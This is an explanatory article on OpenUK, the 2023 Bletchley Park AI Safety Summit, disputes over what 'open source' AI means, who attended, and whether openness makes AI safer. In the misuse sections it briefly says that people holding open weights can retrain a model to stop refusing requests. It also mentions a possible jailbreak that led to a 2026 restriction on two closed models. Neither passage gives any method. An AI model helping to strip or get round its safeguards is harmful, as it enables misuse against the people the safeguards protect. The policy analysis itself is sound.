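# OpenUK and the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

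## OpenUK, the summit and the meaning of "open source" AI

OpenUK is a British not-for-profit that represents people and businesses working in open source software, open data and open hardware. When the UK government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, OpenUK's chief executive, Amanda Brock, asked for those communities to be included in the work on AI safety. Some attendees did not think openness was compatible with safety, and people who argued about "open source" AI often meant different things by the term.

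Brock made the request in a comment on the Bletchley Declaration, the agreement on AI risks that 28 countries and the European Union published on 1 November. *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, an article on the technology news site ITPro, reported that she expected the open source and open data businesses to help shape the transparency that the signatories had called for. In the same article, Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, was much more pessimistic. He thought that open source developers were close behind companies in building the most advanced AI and that they would not follow the guidelines.

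Participants at the summit also disagreed, even within the Chinese contingent. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired a roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI, wondered whether the open source approach could continue for large models that anyone might misuse. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of technology, wanted AI technologies available to the public under open source terms. ITPro concluded in *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* that Brock's side had not won the argument.

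### Whom OpenUK represents

OpenUK is a company limited by guarantee, a form common among British non-profits because it has no shareholders. In its *State of Open* report of 13 July 2023, OpenUK described its focus as people rather than companies, including the many UK-based developers who work remotely for global technology firms. Because it has no traditional membership, it is hard to tell how many developers or businesses support any of its positions.

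OpenUK's figures for the size of the sector also need some care. In its *Written evidence (LLM0115)* to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), dated 13 November 2023, OpenUK credited open source with 27% of the value that the UK technology sector added in 2022. To get this number, its researchers took the average share of revenue that respondents to OpenUK's own survey attributed to open source and applied it to an official figure of £50.71 billion for the IT and software sector. In the July report they rated their confidence in the estimate "medium-low" because the survey did not sample the economy representatively, but OpenUK did not include that warning in its evidence to the Lords.

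Brock, a lawyer, worked for an internet service provider during the dotcom boom, helped draft internet regulation in the early 2000s, and later edited a book on open source law. She draws on this experience to argue for light rules on AI. She says governments are now struggling to replace the internet laws she helped establish, and she expects detailed AI laws to age just as badly.

### The summit

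The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) put attendance at about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. OpenUK, in its *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), put the number at 100 and called the audience narrow.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) focused on frontier AI, by which the signatories mainly meant highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. They recognised that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies suited to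 them. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities, which is the transparency Brock had in mind. The Declaration does not use the words "open source".

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Meta agreed on a plan for testing. China, which had joined the Declaration a day earlier, was not among them. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants wanted tests for risks to national security and public safety before and after a model's release, and governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders carry them out. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute to do this work. The plan contains no separate terms for models that anyone can download, although Meta had released one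 in July.

Participants discussed openness at the summit. The chair's summary lists it among eight matters for future summits, noting that "open-source models" might pose particular risks but might also promote innovation and transparency, including in safety techniques. The summary does not define an open-source model, and OpenUK's main complaint in its evidence to the Lords eleven days later was about this kind of vagueness.

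### What counts as open source

Open source software has a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The standard text is the Open Source Definition, and the non-profit Open Source Initiative approves licences that meet it. This works well for ordinary software because the licence covers code that a programmer can read and alter.

The term "open source" is harder to apply to an AI model. Training sets the values of a very large number of numerical parameters, called weights, and the model's behaviour depends far more on these than on the short program that runs them. A developer can publish the weights, the training code, the training data, or some combination. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer has published the data and code. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's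 service. Brock compared closed models to cars with locked bonnets that only the manufacturer can open, so no local garage can repair them.

In 2023 there was no agreed definition of open source AI. The Open Source Initiative was still consulting on one, and the definition it published in October 2024 required the weights, the training code, and enough information about the data for someone to recreate the system. By OpenUK's count in July 2026, only 25 organisations had endorsed that definition and five models had passed the Initiative's validation. G7 ministers still described the meaning of the term as disputed in 2026.

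Falcon, a large language model from the United Arab Emirates, came out in 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence. In its evidence to the Lords, OpenUK counted Falcon as open source because the licence meets the Open Source Definition and contains no commercial restrictions.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 under its own licence. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to seek a separate commercial licence, on terms that Meta did not disclose. Nobody could use the model's output to improve a competing language model, and an acceptable use policy prohibited certain purposes. OpenUK summarised the fifth and sixth conditions of the Open Source Definition as allowing anyone to use the code for any purpose. Llama 2's licence did not meet these conditions because it restricted both who could use the model and what they could use it for. OpenUK therefore called Llama 2 "open innovation",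 a phrase Meta also used.

OpenUK told the Lords that two ways of sorting software had become tangled. Open source developers divide it into open source and proprietary, while regulators tend to divide it into open and closed. Llama 2 changes sides depending on who is sorting:

| Model | How outsiders get it | Developers' sorting | Regulators' sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | Download, Apache 2.0 licence | Open source | Open |
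| Llama 2 | Download, Meta's own licence | Proprietary | Open |
| ChatGPT | Through OpenAI's service | Proprietary | Closed |

Meta contributed to the confusion over whether Llama 2 was open source. OpenUK told the Lords in November 2023 that Meta's website called the model open innovation and did not claim it was open source. OpenUK's 2026 report said that Mark Zuckerberg had announced the model on Facebook as open source, and that this started a long fight with the open source community. Both statements may be accurate, but a committee that read only the first would have thought careless outsiders had caused the confusion.

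OpenUK also did not apply its own standard to Falcon. Elsewhere in the same evidence, it argued that weights, algorithms, documentation and training data can each be open or not, and that any judgement of open source AI must consider every component as well as the whole. For Falcon, it considered only the licence. The models' licences show that Falcon was open source in the software sense and Llama 2 was not, but they do not settle whether Falcon was open source *AI*, and in 2023 there was no accepted way to decide that.

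### Shades of open

OpenUK uses the phrase "shades of open" for the degrees of openness between a fully open source release and a closed one. It told the Lords that regulating everything labelled "open source" in the same way would be like writing identical law for a lorry, a car and a bicycle.

A loose definition of open source causes problems whether the law is gentler or stricter on open source. The draft EU AI Act was gentler, with an exemption for free and open source software that OpenUK expected to follow the recognised definition. If a regulator read the phrase loosely, Meta could claim the exemption for Llama 2 and still decide the terms on which its biggest rivals used the model. OpenUK warned that companies had a commercial interest in blurring the definition, since a firm that releases a model with restrictions may end up controlling the businesses built on it.

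Under a harsher law, duties designed for a company of Meta's size would also fall on small groups that share their work under Apache 2.0 and keep no commercial hold over it. OpenUK feared that complex rules would lead to regulatory capture, where rules favour the firms they are meant to restrain, because only a few companies could afford to comply. It suggested that legal benefits and liability might vary with the degree of openness, and it preferred a code of conduct to detailed legislation. The proposal is more of a warning to legislators than a scheme they could have enacted, because OpenUK did not say which duties should apply at each degree of openness.

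A bigger difficulty is that OpenUK's shades of openness depend largely on licences, while many people at the summit were worried about misuse. Someone who plans to misuse a model is unlikely to be put off by its licence, and Falcon and Llama 2 were equally available for download. For misuse, the regulators' crude split between open and closed is roughly right. The finer distinctions matter more for competition, liability and exemptions.

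### OpenUK's interest in the matter

OpenUK had a stake in how people described Llama 2. OpenUK (2023) announced its support on the day of the release, with the unanimous backing of its board, and said that the licence would not meet the Open Source Definition. Brock called the decision a "no-brainer". She also played down the licence's cap of 700 million users, pointing out that this was about 13.5% of everyone online, so few services would ever reach it. The arithmetic is right, but critics objected that the clause limited access for certain competitors, as ITPro reported in *Meta's Llama 2 is the 'first' free ChatGPT competitor* (2023). By November OpenUK was more guarded about such licences, and told the Lords that the commercial terms were unknown and the long-term effect unclear.

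In the same evidence, OpenUK said that it was the only "open source" organisation to partner with Meta on the release. This is hard to check because it depends on what counts as an open source organisation. The signatories of the public statement of support that Meta (2023) published include the chief technology officer of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and a co-founder of GitHub, where most open source developers keep their code. The claim looks too strong if companies and their founders count, but nothing on the list obviously contradicts it if OpenUK meant non-profit bodies that represent open source. The list does not include Brock or OpenUK, though a byline on an article by Brock that same week described OpenUK as a partner and supporter listed by Meta.

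OpenUK relies on sponsorship, grants and donations, and its general sponsors provide its base income each year. GitHub and the cloud company Civo sponsored the July 2023 report. OpenUK (2024) thanked Google, Microsoft and Stability AI, among others, for paying towards its conference that February, and by July 2026 its general sponsors were Arm, GitHub, Google, Linaro, Microsoft and Red Hat. Meta appears in none of these lists. Microsoft, however, distributed Llama 2 through its Azure cloud service, and one of its lawyers, Sonia Cooper, was OpenUK's lead on data policy in 2023. OpenUK states in the July 2023 report that sponsors neither approve nor disapprove its content.

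OpenUK held this position before the summit. In the July report, published sixteen weeks earlier, Brock wrote about "shades of openness" and the need for clearer terms. Her team had changed the report's title from "Open Source AI" to "AI Openness" while working on it. She said governments had to choose between control through transparency and a proprietary "black box" in the hands of a few firms. Her survey gave this only partial support. 40% of respondents agreed that open source software could solve concerns about who owns AI, 15% disagreed and 45% were neutral. Most respondents worked in industries that had adopted AI early.

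The report also appeared five days before Llama 2, so its date is little evidence of whether the partnership with Meta influenced OpenUK's thinking. The report shows that OpenUK had the summit in mind. OpenUK noted that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced the event in June, and took an invitation to a small round table with the AI minister, Lord Camrose, as a sign that government was starting to listen. In the week of the Llama 2 release, Brock addressed Sunak more directly in an opinion piece in TheArticle, *For AI, Meta's release of Llama 2 is a game changer*. She wrote that Meta had not gone far enough and that developers now also needed the recipe and the training data. If Sunak wanted Britain to lead in AI, she argued, he would have to understand that before the autumn and get past the "nay-sayers".

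## Were open source representatives left out of the summit?

Open source representatives were mostly left out, if the term means the non-profit bodies that look after open source software and speak for the people who write it. The official list of attendees does not include OpenUK, the Open Source Initiative or the Linux Foundation, which hosts many of the largest open source projects. The Mozilla Foundation was listed, though, as were several groups that were publishing models for anyone to download. Participants also discussed open models a good deal more than OpenUK later suggested.

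### What OpenUK said, and when

Brock told ITPro that the Declaration would need practical detail, and she asked for inclusion in the work still to come. During the summit, she did not accuse the government of shutting anyone out. A second ITPro article described her as supportive of the government's aims but keen to involve more people. It was ITPro that claimed, in a heading, that open source had been "left out in the cold".

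OpenUK wrote in its evidence to the Lords on 13 November that a few companies with open source products had taken part in discussions, but that "the representatives of the open source community have not been included". It was answering a question about the government's AI white paper and the spread of open-source models, and its complaint was about all the policy discussions it had seen so far, not Bletchley in particular.

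This was too strong as a claim about policy in general. In the same evidence, OpenUK reported bringing engineers, data scientists, lawyers and policy experts to a round table for the government's Office for AI on the white paper in July 2023. So officials had heard from at least one body that represents open source. OpenUK could reasonably have said that one round table wasn't enough. It did ask for much more contact, and offered a consultation room at its February 2024 conference where departments could meet developers.

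Bletchley later became the main example. OpenUK's *AI Action Summit / Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA AI Openness Report* (2025), written at the third summit, in Paris, called Bletchley a "small, closed event". In OpenUK's *AI Impact Summit 2026 AI Openness Report* (2026), written at the next summit, in Delhi, Brock made a similar point and said only 100 people had attended Bletchley. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, had planned for about that many, so OpenUK may have been repeating the planned figure. The description "small, closed event" is fair even by the government's count of 150, since Paris had almost 1,000 people and guests at Bletchley needed an invitation.

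### The argument behind the complaint

OpenUK's evidence to the Lords contains an argument about why the absence mattered:

1. The open source community has foundations and other bodies of its own, and companies that sell open source products cannot stand in for them.
2. Those bodies were missing from the discussions.
3. Without them, officials did not understand what open source is or how it works.
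4. Officials who do not understand open source are likely to make bad law.

OpenUK also suggested the reverse, that officials had left the open source community out because they did not understand it. Both could be true, but if the misunderstanding came first, an invitation to Bletchley would have only partly corrected it.

The community has its own bodies, but they disagree with each other. OpenUK says its partnership with Meta on Llama 2 had already set it apart from its peers. The disagreements continued after the summit. When the Open Source Initiative published its definition of open source AI in October 2024, critics objected that it did not require developers to disclose enough about their data. Some doubted that a second definition was needed. The Free Software Foundation, an older group that campaigns for users' freedom to study and change software, announced that month that it was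 drafting its own statement. The Open Source Alliance formed in 2025 in response to the Initiative's definition and set out to define "open weights" separately. A summit organiser who had invited any one of these bodies would have heard one side of an unsettled argument.

There is still a good reason to include such bodies. A foundation that licenses software to everyone has less to gain from blurring the definition of open source than a company releasing a model on its own terms, although sponsors may influence foundations too.

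### Who was in the room

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which it updated the day before the summit, has 120 entries: 27 governments besides the host, 7 multilateral organisations, 46 entries under academia and civil society, and 40 under industry. About 150 people attended, so most of those listed can have sent no more than one person.

Developers of open models were well represented. The attendee list included Stability AI, Hugging Face, the French company Mistral, and Meta, the maker of Llama 2. It also included the Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi research centre that built Falcon, under academia and civil society.

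OpenUK had conceded that some companies were included, so most of these names do not contradict its claim. EleutherAI and Mozilla are harder to reconcile with it. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that grew out of an online volunteer community, and it publishes its models and code for others to build on. It is much closer than Meta to the collaborative development that OpenUK describes, although the government listed it with industry. The Mozilla Foundation is the non-profit parent of the company that makes the open source Firefox browser. Mozilla had also gathered signatures that week for a joint statement on openness, and some signatories attended the summit.

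OpenUK describes open source foundations as the custodians of open source software, and Mozilla fits that description. Mozilla looks after its own projects and has no mandate from other developers, but the same is true of most foundations and of OpenUK. The summit therefore had one open source foundation, but none of the bodies whose main job is to define open source or represent it across many projects.

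No organisation specifically representing British open source attended the summit. The news site UKTN counted 20 of the 40 industry attendees as based in the United States. techUK, the general trade association for the British tech sector, had a place at the summit. The UK government also named it as a host of talks before the summit, along with the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute. None of the four specialises in open source.

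The organisers could defend leaving out open source foundations, but they could easily have added a place for the Open Source Initiative, which was already working on a definition of open source AI. The summit was about the most advanced models, and foundations that maintain web servers and programming languages have no special knowledge of biological weapons. A meeting of 150 people also has to leave out nearly everyone. However, the organisers had put open source on the agenda for two of the eight roundtables on the first day, and they found several places for research groups concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety.

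### The unions' complaint

Others objected too. Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, civil society groups and individuals wrote to Sunak to complain that the people most affected by AI had little say in the event. They wanted workers and communities included because AI would change their lives, and they thought the summit focused too much on remote dangers. OpenUK, by contrast, wanted the open source community included for its expertise and for what open source could add to the economy.

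The attendee list gives more support to the unions' complaint, as it includes no trade unions. Civil society as a whole was less neglected, with places for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which all work on the harms AI already causes.

Some participants agreed with part of the unions' case. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who chaired the roundtable on AI's effects on society, recorded that governments should involve a wide cross-section of citizens, including young people. The scientists' roundtable noted that "there are many voices that need to be heard". None of the chairs recorded a call to involve open source bodies.

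### How often people said "open source"

In its Paris report, OpenUK repeated a story that the words "open source" were "uttered twice" at Bletchley, once by representatives of China and once by the French. Brock presented this as hearsay, writing "the story goes", and gave no source. A year later, on the first page of its Delhi report, OpenUK credited the words to the French and US delegations only. On the second page, it wrote that the Chinese and French had driven the conversation on open source.

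The claim that open source representatives were left out is wrong if it refers to the whole summit. ITPro alone quoted two Chinese participants, Wu Zhaohui and Yi Zeng, on open source, not counting anyone from France or the United States.

The official notes show a wider discussion. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of the chairs' notes on the eight roundtables of 1 November, has seven references to open models or open release:

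| Roundtable | Wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advances | "open-source" | Session description |
| Unpredictable advances | "open access model" or "models", three times | Chair's points |
| National policy | "open-source AI models" | Session description |
| International cooperation | "open-source models" | Chair's points |
| Science | "open and closed release" | Chair's points |

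These notes are summaries, so they do not record how many times anyone said a particular phrase. Two of the seven references come from session descriptions. The organisers seem to have written these in advance, since another description is in the future tense, so the two references are evidence of what the organisers wanted people to discuss. The other five come from three roundtables and are better evidence that people did discuss the subject.

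The national policy roundtable may be an exception. According to its description, it would discuss approaches to open-source models, but its chair, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, recorded no points about them. OpenUK's concerns about legislation would have fitted best in this session. The UK government's separate document for the second day, also titled *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), does not mention open models, although the summit chair's overall summary, published on 2 November, recorded a debate about them.

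Read more charitably, the story was only about formal speeches by national delegations. That would exclude the roundtables, and perhaps Yi, who was speaking as a chair, but OpenUK would still have given two versions of which delegations spoke. Either way, participants did discuss open source, in some cases with concern about misuse, so the story does not support the idea that they ignored it. They did so without most of the bodies that OpenUK thought should explain it to them.

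### Did officials misunderstand the term?

OpenUK had reason to think that open source representatives were left out of the summit. In their notes, the chairs used "open-source", "open access" and "open release" with overlapping meanings and did not define any of them, so a reader cannot tell whether a model like Llama 2 was supposed to count as open source.

The vagueness didn't affect every point, though. Yi's roundtable noted that nobody can withdraw an "open access" model after its release. This is true of any model that people have downloaded, whatever its licence, so officials who knew the Open Source Definition well would have had the same worry. "Open access" is arguably a better term for such models than "open source".

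Later events also make it doubtful that the confusion arose because open source groups were absent. These groups had dozens of events and hundreds of speakers at the Delhi summit in February 2026, but OpenUK found that people there used "open source", "open weights" and "digital public good" inconsistently, often without knowing that some of these terms had established definitions. Sarvam, an Indian company with government funding, launched two small language models amid announcements about open source, but their licence required written permission for any commercial use. By OpenUK's standard the models were not even open-weight, though Sarvam planned to release them again the following week on more open terms.

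OpenUK reported that the Open Source Initiative had taken part in a meeting of G7 digital ministers in May 2026, yet the ministers still treated the term open source AI as disputed. Inviting open source representatives to Bletchley in 2023 might have helped officials learn the difference between Falcon and Llama 2, but it couldn't have given them a settled definition of open source AI, because there wasn't one.

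### Did bad law follow?

After the summit, BetaNews' *A practical solution to the AI challenge* noted that the UK had not followed the European Union in legislating on AI. In May 2024 Sunak promised "a very high bar for any restrictions on open source", according to Computing's *How the UK can stay one move ahead in AI policy chess*. The same day, the UK's AI Safety Institute released its model-testing software under an open source licence.

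The next government announced an AI bill in 2024, but there was still no draft when OpenUK reported from Paris in February 2025. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government still struggling in October 2026 to agree on how far its rules should go. Meanwhile, the government had come to support open source publicly. Its *New backing for open source AI builders* described a fellowship programme that brings university experts into government to build open-source AI tools for public services, and the government's aim of attracting more open source developers to Britain.

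OpenUK warned that leaving the open source community out would lead to bad law. Three years later there is no British law to judge, but this doesn't refute the warning. Continued lobbying by OpenUK and others after the summit may have helped, and a law could still come.

OpenUK's example of bad law, the EU AI Act, fits the argument poorly. OpenUK thought the drafters had probably chosen the phrase "free and open source software" on purpose, to avoid the confusion Llama 2 was causing. If so, they understood the term and still wrote rules that OpenUK considered too complex. Knowing what open source means helps drafters write an exemption, but it doesn't settle how strict the rest of the law should be.

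The Lords committee was more receptive than the summit. Its report came out in February 2024, within three months of the complaint. In it, the committee warned about regulatory capture, one of OpenUK's main worries, and wanted the government to make competition an explicit aim of its AI policy. It also accepted that the meaning of "open source" in AI was disputed. OpenUK later called the report important for recognising this and the shades of openness. It is hard to know how much OpenUK influenced the report, since its submission was numbered 115 and other witnesses had similar concerns.

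### Paris and Delhi

OpenUK had far better access to the later summits. Brock gave a keynote in January 2025 at an open source conference that was part of the Paris summit's official fringe, and attended the summit itself in February. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known licences for sharing creative work, was also an official participant, according to its *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society’s (Possible) Impact* (2025).

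Open source also featured in the Paris summit's outcomes. The organisers announced ROOST, a project to build open source safety tools, with about $30 million, and Current AI, a foundation for public interest AI, with €400 million. OpenUK credited the French open source community and President Macron's policies. At the time, it called open source "a universal theme across the summit", but by February 2026 Brock wrote of Paris's "limited mentions of open source", which made Delhi look like a bigger advance. Her descriptions of earlier summits seem to depend partly on what she is comparing them with, which is another reason to be careful with what OpenUK wrote about Bletchley years later.

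OpenUK started work on the Delhi summit early, hosting a London dinner in November 2025 for Abhishek Singh, the Indian official leading the summit (OpenUK, 2025). The guests included British politicians and technology companies. The week before the summit, OpenUK (2026) announced that it would host a panel on the main programme and that Brock would join the closed leaders' day. The summit's website listed her as a keynote attendee. Computer Weekly reported that, in a video shown at a British High Commission event, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, endorsed OpenUK and the goal of making Britain the "home of open source AI".

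This gave OpenUK little influence over decisions. The leaders' day had an audience of about 7,000, but the conversations with world leaders included 16 chief executives of large companies and nobody from open source or civil society. Lwin (2026) summed up civil society's position as "presence but no power" in the press release for the report, *OpenUK Report on AI Openness at the Delhi Impact Summit 2026*. In the report itself, Brock wrote that the key conversations involved a narrower group than at past summits, including Bletchley.

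She also said that open source experts miss these meetings because most never hear about them and those who do find it hard to get in, while wealthy companies and people with full-time policy jobs are already there. James Lovegrove, director of policy at the open source company Red Hat, said at a panel in Delhi that only a handful of people in the world combine real expertise in open source with policy work. If he is right, governments have very few people to invite, and a general call for "the community" to attend won't help them much unless someone tells them whom to ask.

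## Does openness make AI safer? OpenUK's case at the AI Fringe

Openness reduces some of the risks of AI and increases others. In November 2023, Brock argued that openness makes AI safer, making part of her case at the AI Fringe, a series of public events held in London and elsewhere alongside the invitation-only summit. Her case was strongest on the danger of relying on one company's model and weakest on misuse, because nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

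### The session at the British Library

On 2 November, the summit's second day, Brock spoke with Peter Cihon, a senior policy manager at GitHub, in a free half-hour session at the British Library. According to OpenUK's event listing, *Striking the balance* (2023), they would discuss the benefits and risks of open models, questions of liability and safety, and how open source had sped up research on generative AI.

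No recording or transcript appears to be public. The fullest account is a few paragraphs in Politico's *Open Season* (2023), published the next day. According to Politico, Brock argued that open models reduce the risk of systemic failures from over-dependence on one company's model, and that they are far more transparent. She also said that people at recent party conferences had told her open source needed regulation but could not tell her what it was. In its evidence to the Lords eleven days later, OpenUK added that people have to understand a risk before they can manage it, and that bad actors get hold of new technology anyway.

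Nobody on stage was there to argue against OpenUK's case, and GitHub had sponsored OpenUK's July report. The main objections came from people who were at Bletchley or commenting on it, and there is no sign that they were responding to Brock.

### Dependence on one company

If thousands of businesses build on the same closed model, they all suffer when its developer makes a mistake, goes offline or withdraws it. With an open-weight model, each business can run its own copy and pay anyone it chooses to maintain it.

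Openness makes it easier for businesses to switch models, but they can still end up depending on the same one. In July 2026 OpenUK counted more than 200,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. A flaw in an original model could pass into many of these versions, and nobody could correct them all at once.

Brock's argument looked much stronger after June 2026. On 12 June the US government restricted two of Anthropic's closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to US citizens, and Anthropic cut off access worldwide. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, except for China. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who maintains several open source projects, told OpenUK that losing Fable meant waiting for others to report security flaws instead of scanning for them first. Madhavapeddy turned to DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, but found it expensive to run and conceded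 that the switch replaced one dependency with another.

However, the US government had acted on evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic could withdraw the models only because it had kept the weights to itself. A developer could not have done the same with a model that was already on other people's computers. The episode shows the risk of depending on one company, but critics of open release want developers to keep the power to withdraw a model.

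### Transparency

Researchers who have a model's weights can run any test they like without the developer's permission and study what happens inside the model. Yi Zeng's roundtable at Bletchley accepted this and named transparency and research as benefits of open access models.

But weights are much harder to read than code. OpenUK told the Lords that "many eyes make bugs shallow", a programmers' saying that faults are found faster when more people can look for them. A programmer can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines and correct them, but nobody can reliably spot a dangerous ability by reading a model's billions of weights. Testers mostly find such abilities by trying the model, and they can do some of this testing on a closed model too.

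Weights also reveal little about how a developer trained a model. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score in December 2025 was 41. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release open-weight models. OpenUK included these scores in its July 2026 report, where its research director, Jennifer Barth, wrote that weights do not give a full view of the data, methods or decisions behind a model. Brock had asked for the training data and the recipe in July 2023. Her claim about transparency fits that kind of release better than it fits Llama 2.

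### Understanding a risk before accepting it

In its evidence to the Lords, OpenUK argued that risk "must be understood" and is not always bad. Once decision-makers understood a risk, they could decide how much to accept and balance protecting citizens against innovation. OpenUK thought Britain's reputation for risk aversion had held innovation back, and it wanted rules that could change as people learned more.

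This approach works best when people can reverse their decisions, and as Yi's roundtable noted, nobody can withdraw a released model. According to the UK government's notes, the participants expected future models to surprise their creators and wanted developers to test new ones rigorously in secure conditions. The scientists' roundtable thought the companies that sell AI should remain responsible for proving it is safe. If people have to understand a risk before accepting it, they need to do most of the work of understanding a powerful model's risks before anyone releases its weights.

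OpenUK could reply that outsiders discover things a company's own testers miss, and that researchers can learn a lot from smaller models with less danger. The scientists' roundtable agreed that a model's size matters when choosing between open and closed release. This is a good argument for releasing some models and holding others back. OpenUK's licence-based shades of openness don't help much with that choice.

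### Bad actors and the Llama leak

OpenUK told the Lords that the risks of opening up large language models were "largely the same" as those of closed systems. It accepted that openness might help bad actors, but said they can generally get access to innovation anyway. It gave the example of Meta's first Llama model, which leaked in March 2023, within about a week of Meta sharing it for research only.

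The leak is poor evidence for releasing models. It shows that weights shared with a limited group can leak, but not that criminals can get weights that a developer has never shared. It better supports the critics' point, since Meta couldn't recall the copies.

OpenUK was partly right that closed models carry the same risks. The roundtable on misuse concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it slightly easier for less sophisticated people to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons, and GPT-4 was closed. But the developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious use, close accounts and improve the safeguards for everyone. Someone who has an open model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests and then use it in private.

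Yi worried about the misuse of large open models but acknowledged the benefits of open source. He told the summit that his generation of computer scientists had gained a great deal from Linux and BSD, two open source operating systems, ITPro reported.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who attended the roundtables, told Politico that the arguments for open source were "a bit like saying anyone can have a gun". She also said that a ban would hand all the power to the big companies, and that the sessions she attended reached no real consensus. The gun comparison captures the worry about giving everyone access, but it leaves out the many harmless uses of language models. Her point about a ban is closer to Brock's position. Misuse by many people and control by a few companies are both dangers, and a rule that reduces one can worsen the other.

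Joseph Thacker, the security researcher who doubted that open source developers would follow the Bletchley guidelines, was thinking of "developers in their basement". OpenUK responded to such worries by saying that open source communities respect the law as much as the rest of society does, and that a code of conduct could encourage responsible practices. Thacker seems to have been mostly wrong about who would build the most capable open models. By July 2026, according to OpenUK, companies were producing most foundation models internally and releasing them complete. Governments can find those companies and ask them to test their models before release. Thacker's doubt applies better after release, when anyone can alter a model without telling a government.

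### Marginal risk

According to *Open Season*, Cihon suggested making the argument more precise by asking two questions about any potential misuse. The first is how much AI adds to the problem, for example how bad misinformation becomes once people can use AI to produce it. The second is how large the marginal risk is, meaning the harm a released model adds beyond what people could already do without it.

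A criminal who wants to write convincing scam emails can already write them by hand, pay someone else, try a closed chatbot or download an older open model. If a new open model makes the emails only slightly better, banning it would prevent little harm. Banning a model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon might prevent much more. The test doesn't favour open or closed models in advance. It requires evidence about each kind of harm, and there was little of it in 2023.

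One difficulty with the test is that every release changes what people can already do. Ten successive models could each add a small risk compared with the one before, and together add a large one. A regulator who looked only at the latest model would approve all ten. The test also needs to include the benefits to people defending against attacks, or it will make openness look worse than it is.

Cihon said "regulation is needed today", but that it should depend mainly on whether a use is high-risk, as in the EU's AI Act, rather than on whether a model is open or closed. OpenUK also preferred to regulate uses, with stricter rules in finance and health care. But it thought much of the necessary law already existed, so Cihon sounded keener on new regulation.

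Rules about how AI is used suit hospitals and banks, which regulators can inspect. They do much less to stop someone secretly using a model to plan an attack. In that case, the model's openness matters because it determines whether the developer can still intervene.

### What business professionals told OpenUK

Two days before the session, OpenUK published a poll of business professionals. Angert (2023), in *OpenUK shares results of AI opinion poll 2023*, gave these results, among others:

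| Respondents | What they believed |
|---|---|
| 92% | It is important to know what data trained a model, and to make this information openly available |
| 83% | Open models are important for transparency and security in business processes and infrastructure |
| 75% | It is important to open up large language models so that businesses and individuals in the UK have access |
| 70% | Open models are important for fair competition and for the UK's own AI capabilities |
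| 35% | Openness in AI means speed of innovation |

Angert did not give the sample size, the name of a polling company or the wording of the questions. These details are also missing from the text of OpenUK's page about the poll, *Open Source AI*, and from a trade press reprint, Digitalisation World's *75% of business professionals want LLMs to be open*, so it is unclear how many people the 75% represents.

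It is also unclear what respondents meant by opening up a model. OpenUK had complained about other people using "open" loosely, but it did so itself in the same press release, where Angert wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to "open up" their models to the UK government for research and safety purposes. Access for one government is very different from letting everyone download the weights.

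Even a large and careful poll could not show that open models are safe, because finding out whether a model would help someone attack a power station requires testing the model. Business professionals do know what they want from their suppliers, so their wish to know about training data is good evidence of demand for transparency. The 35% figure is interesting because Brock said in the same release that the open community's access to a large language model had heavily driven AI's development over the past year. Her respondents seem to have cared more about transparency than speed.

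### Dowden's "very high bar"

Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, gave Brock's side some encouragement that week. He told Politico that tiny start-ups had become billion-dollar companies within months "off the back of open source", so there was "a very high bar" to restricting it in any way. *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit* (Wodecki, 2023) quoted him making the same point about spreading AI to the developing world.

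Brock welcomed the remark, telling Wodecki that recognising open source's economic value, its role in democratising technology and the trust that transparency builds was "critical to the evolution of AI". The education company DeepLearning.AI was also pleased, writing "We heartily agree!" in its newsletter item *Countries and tech giants collaborate on global AI safety regulation*.

There is no evidence that Brock influenced Dowden. Dowden was a senior minister who chaired a roundtable at Bletchley on the day of her session, and he had plenty of other sources of advice. In both quotations he gave economic growth and wider access as his reasons, and he did not say that open models were safer.

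### Opening the test instead of the model

The UK's AI Safety Institute released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 under the open source MIT licence. In Computing, Brock called the use of open source "a stroke of genius". She said in BetaNews that other organisations could build on the software instead of starting from scratch, and that AI companies could read the code and connect it to their own systems. Companies could also test their own models, since the Institute could not test everything. She hoped Inspect would become the standard tool around the world.

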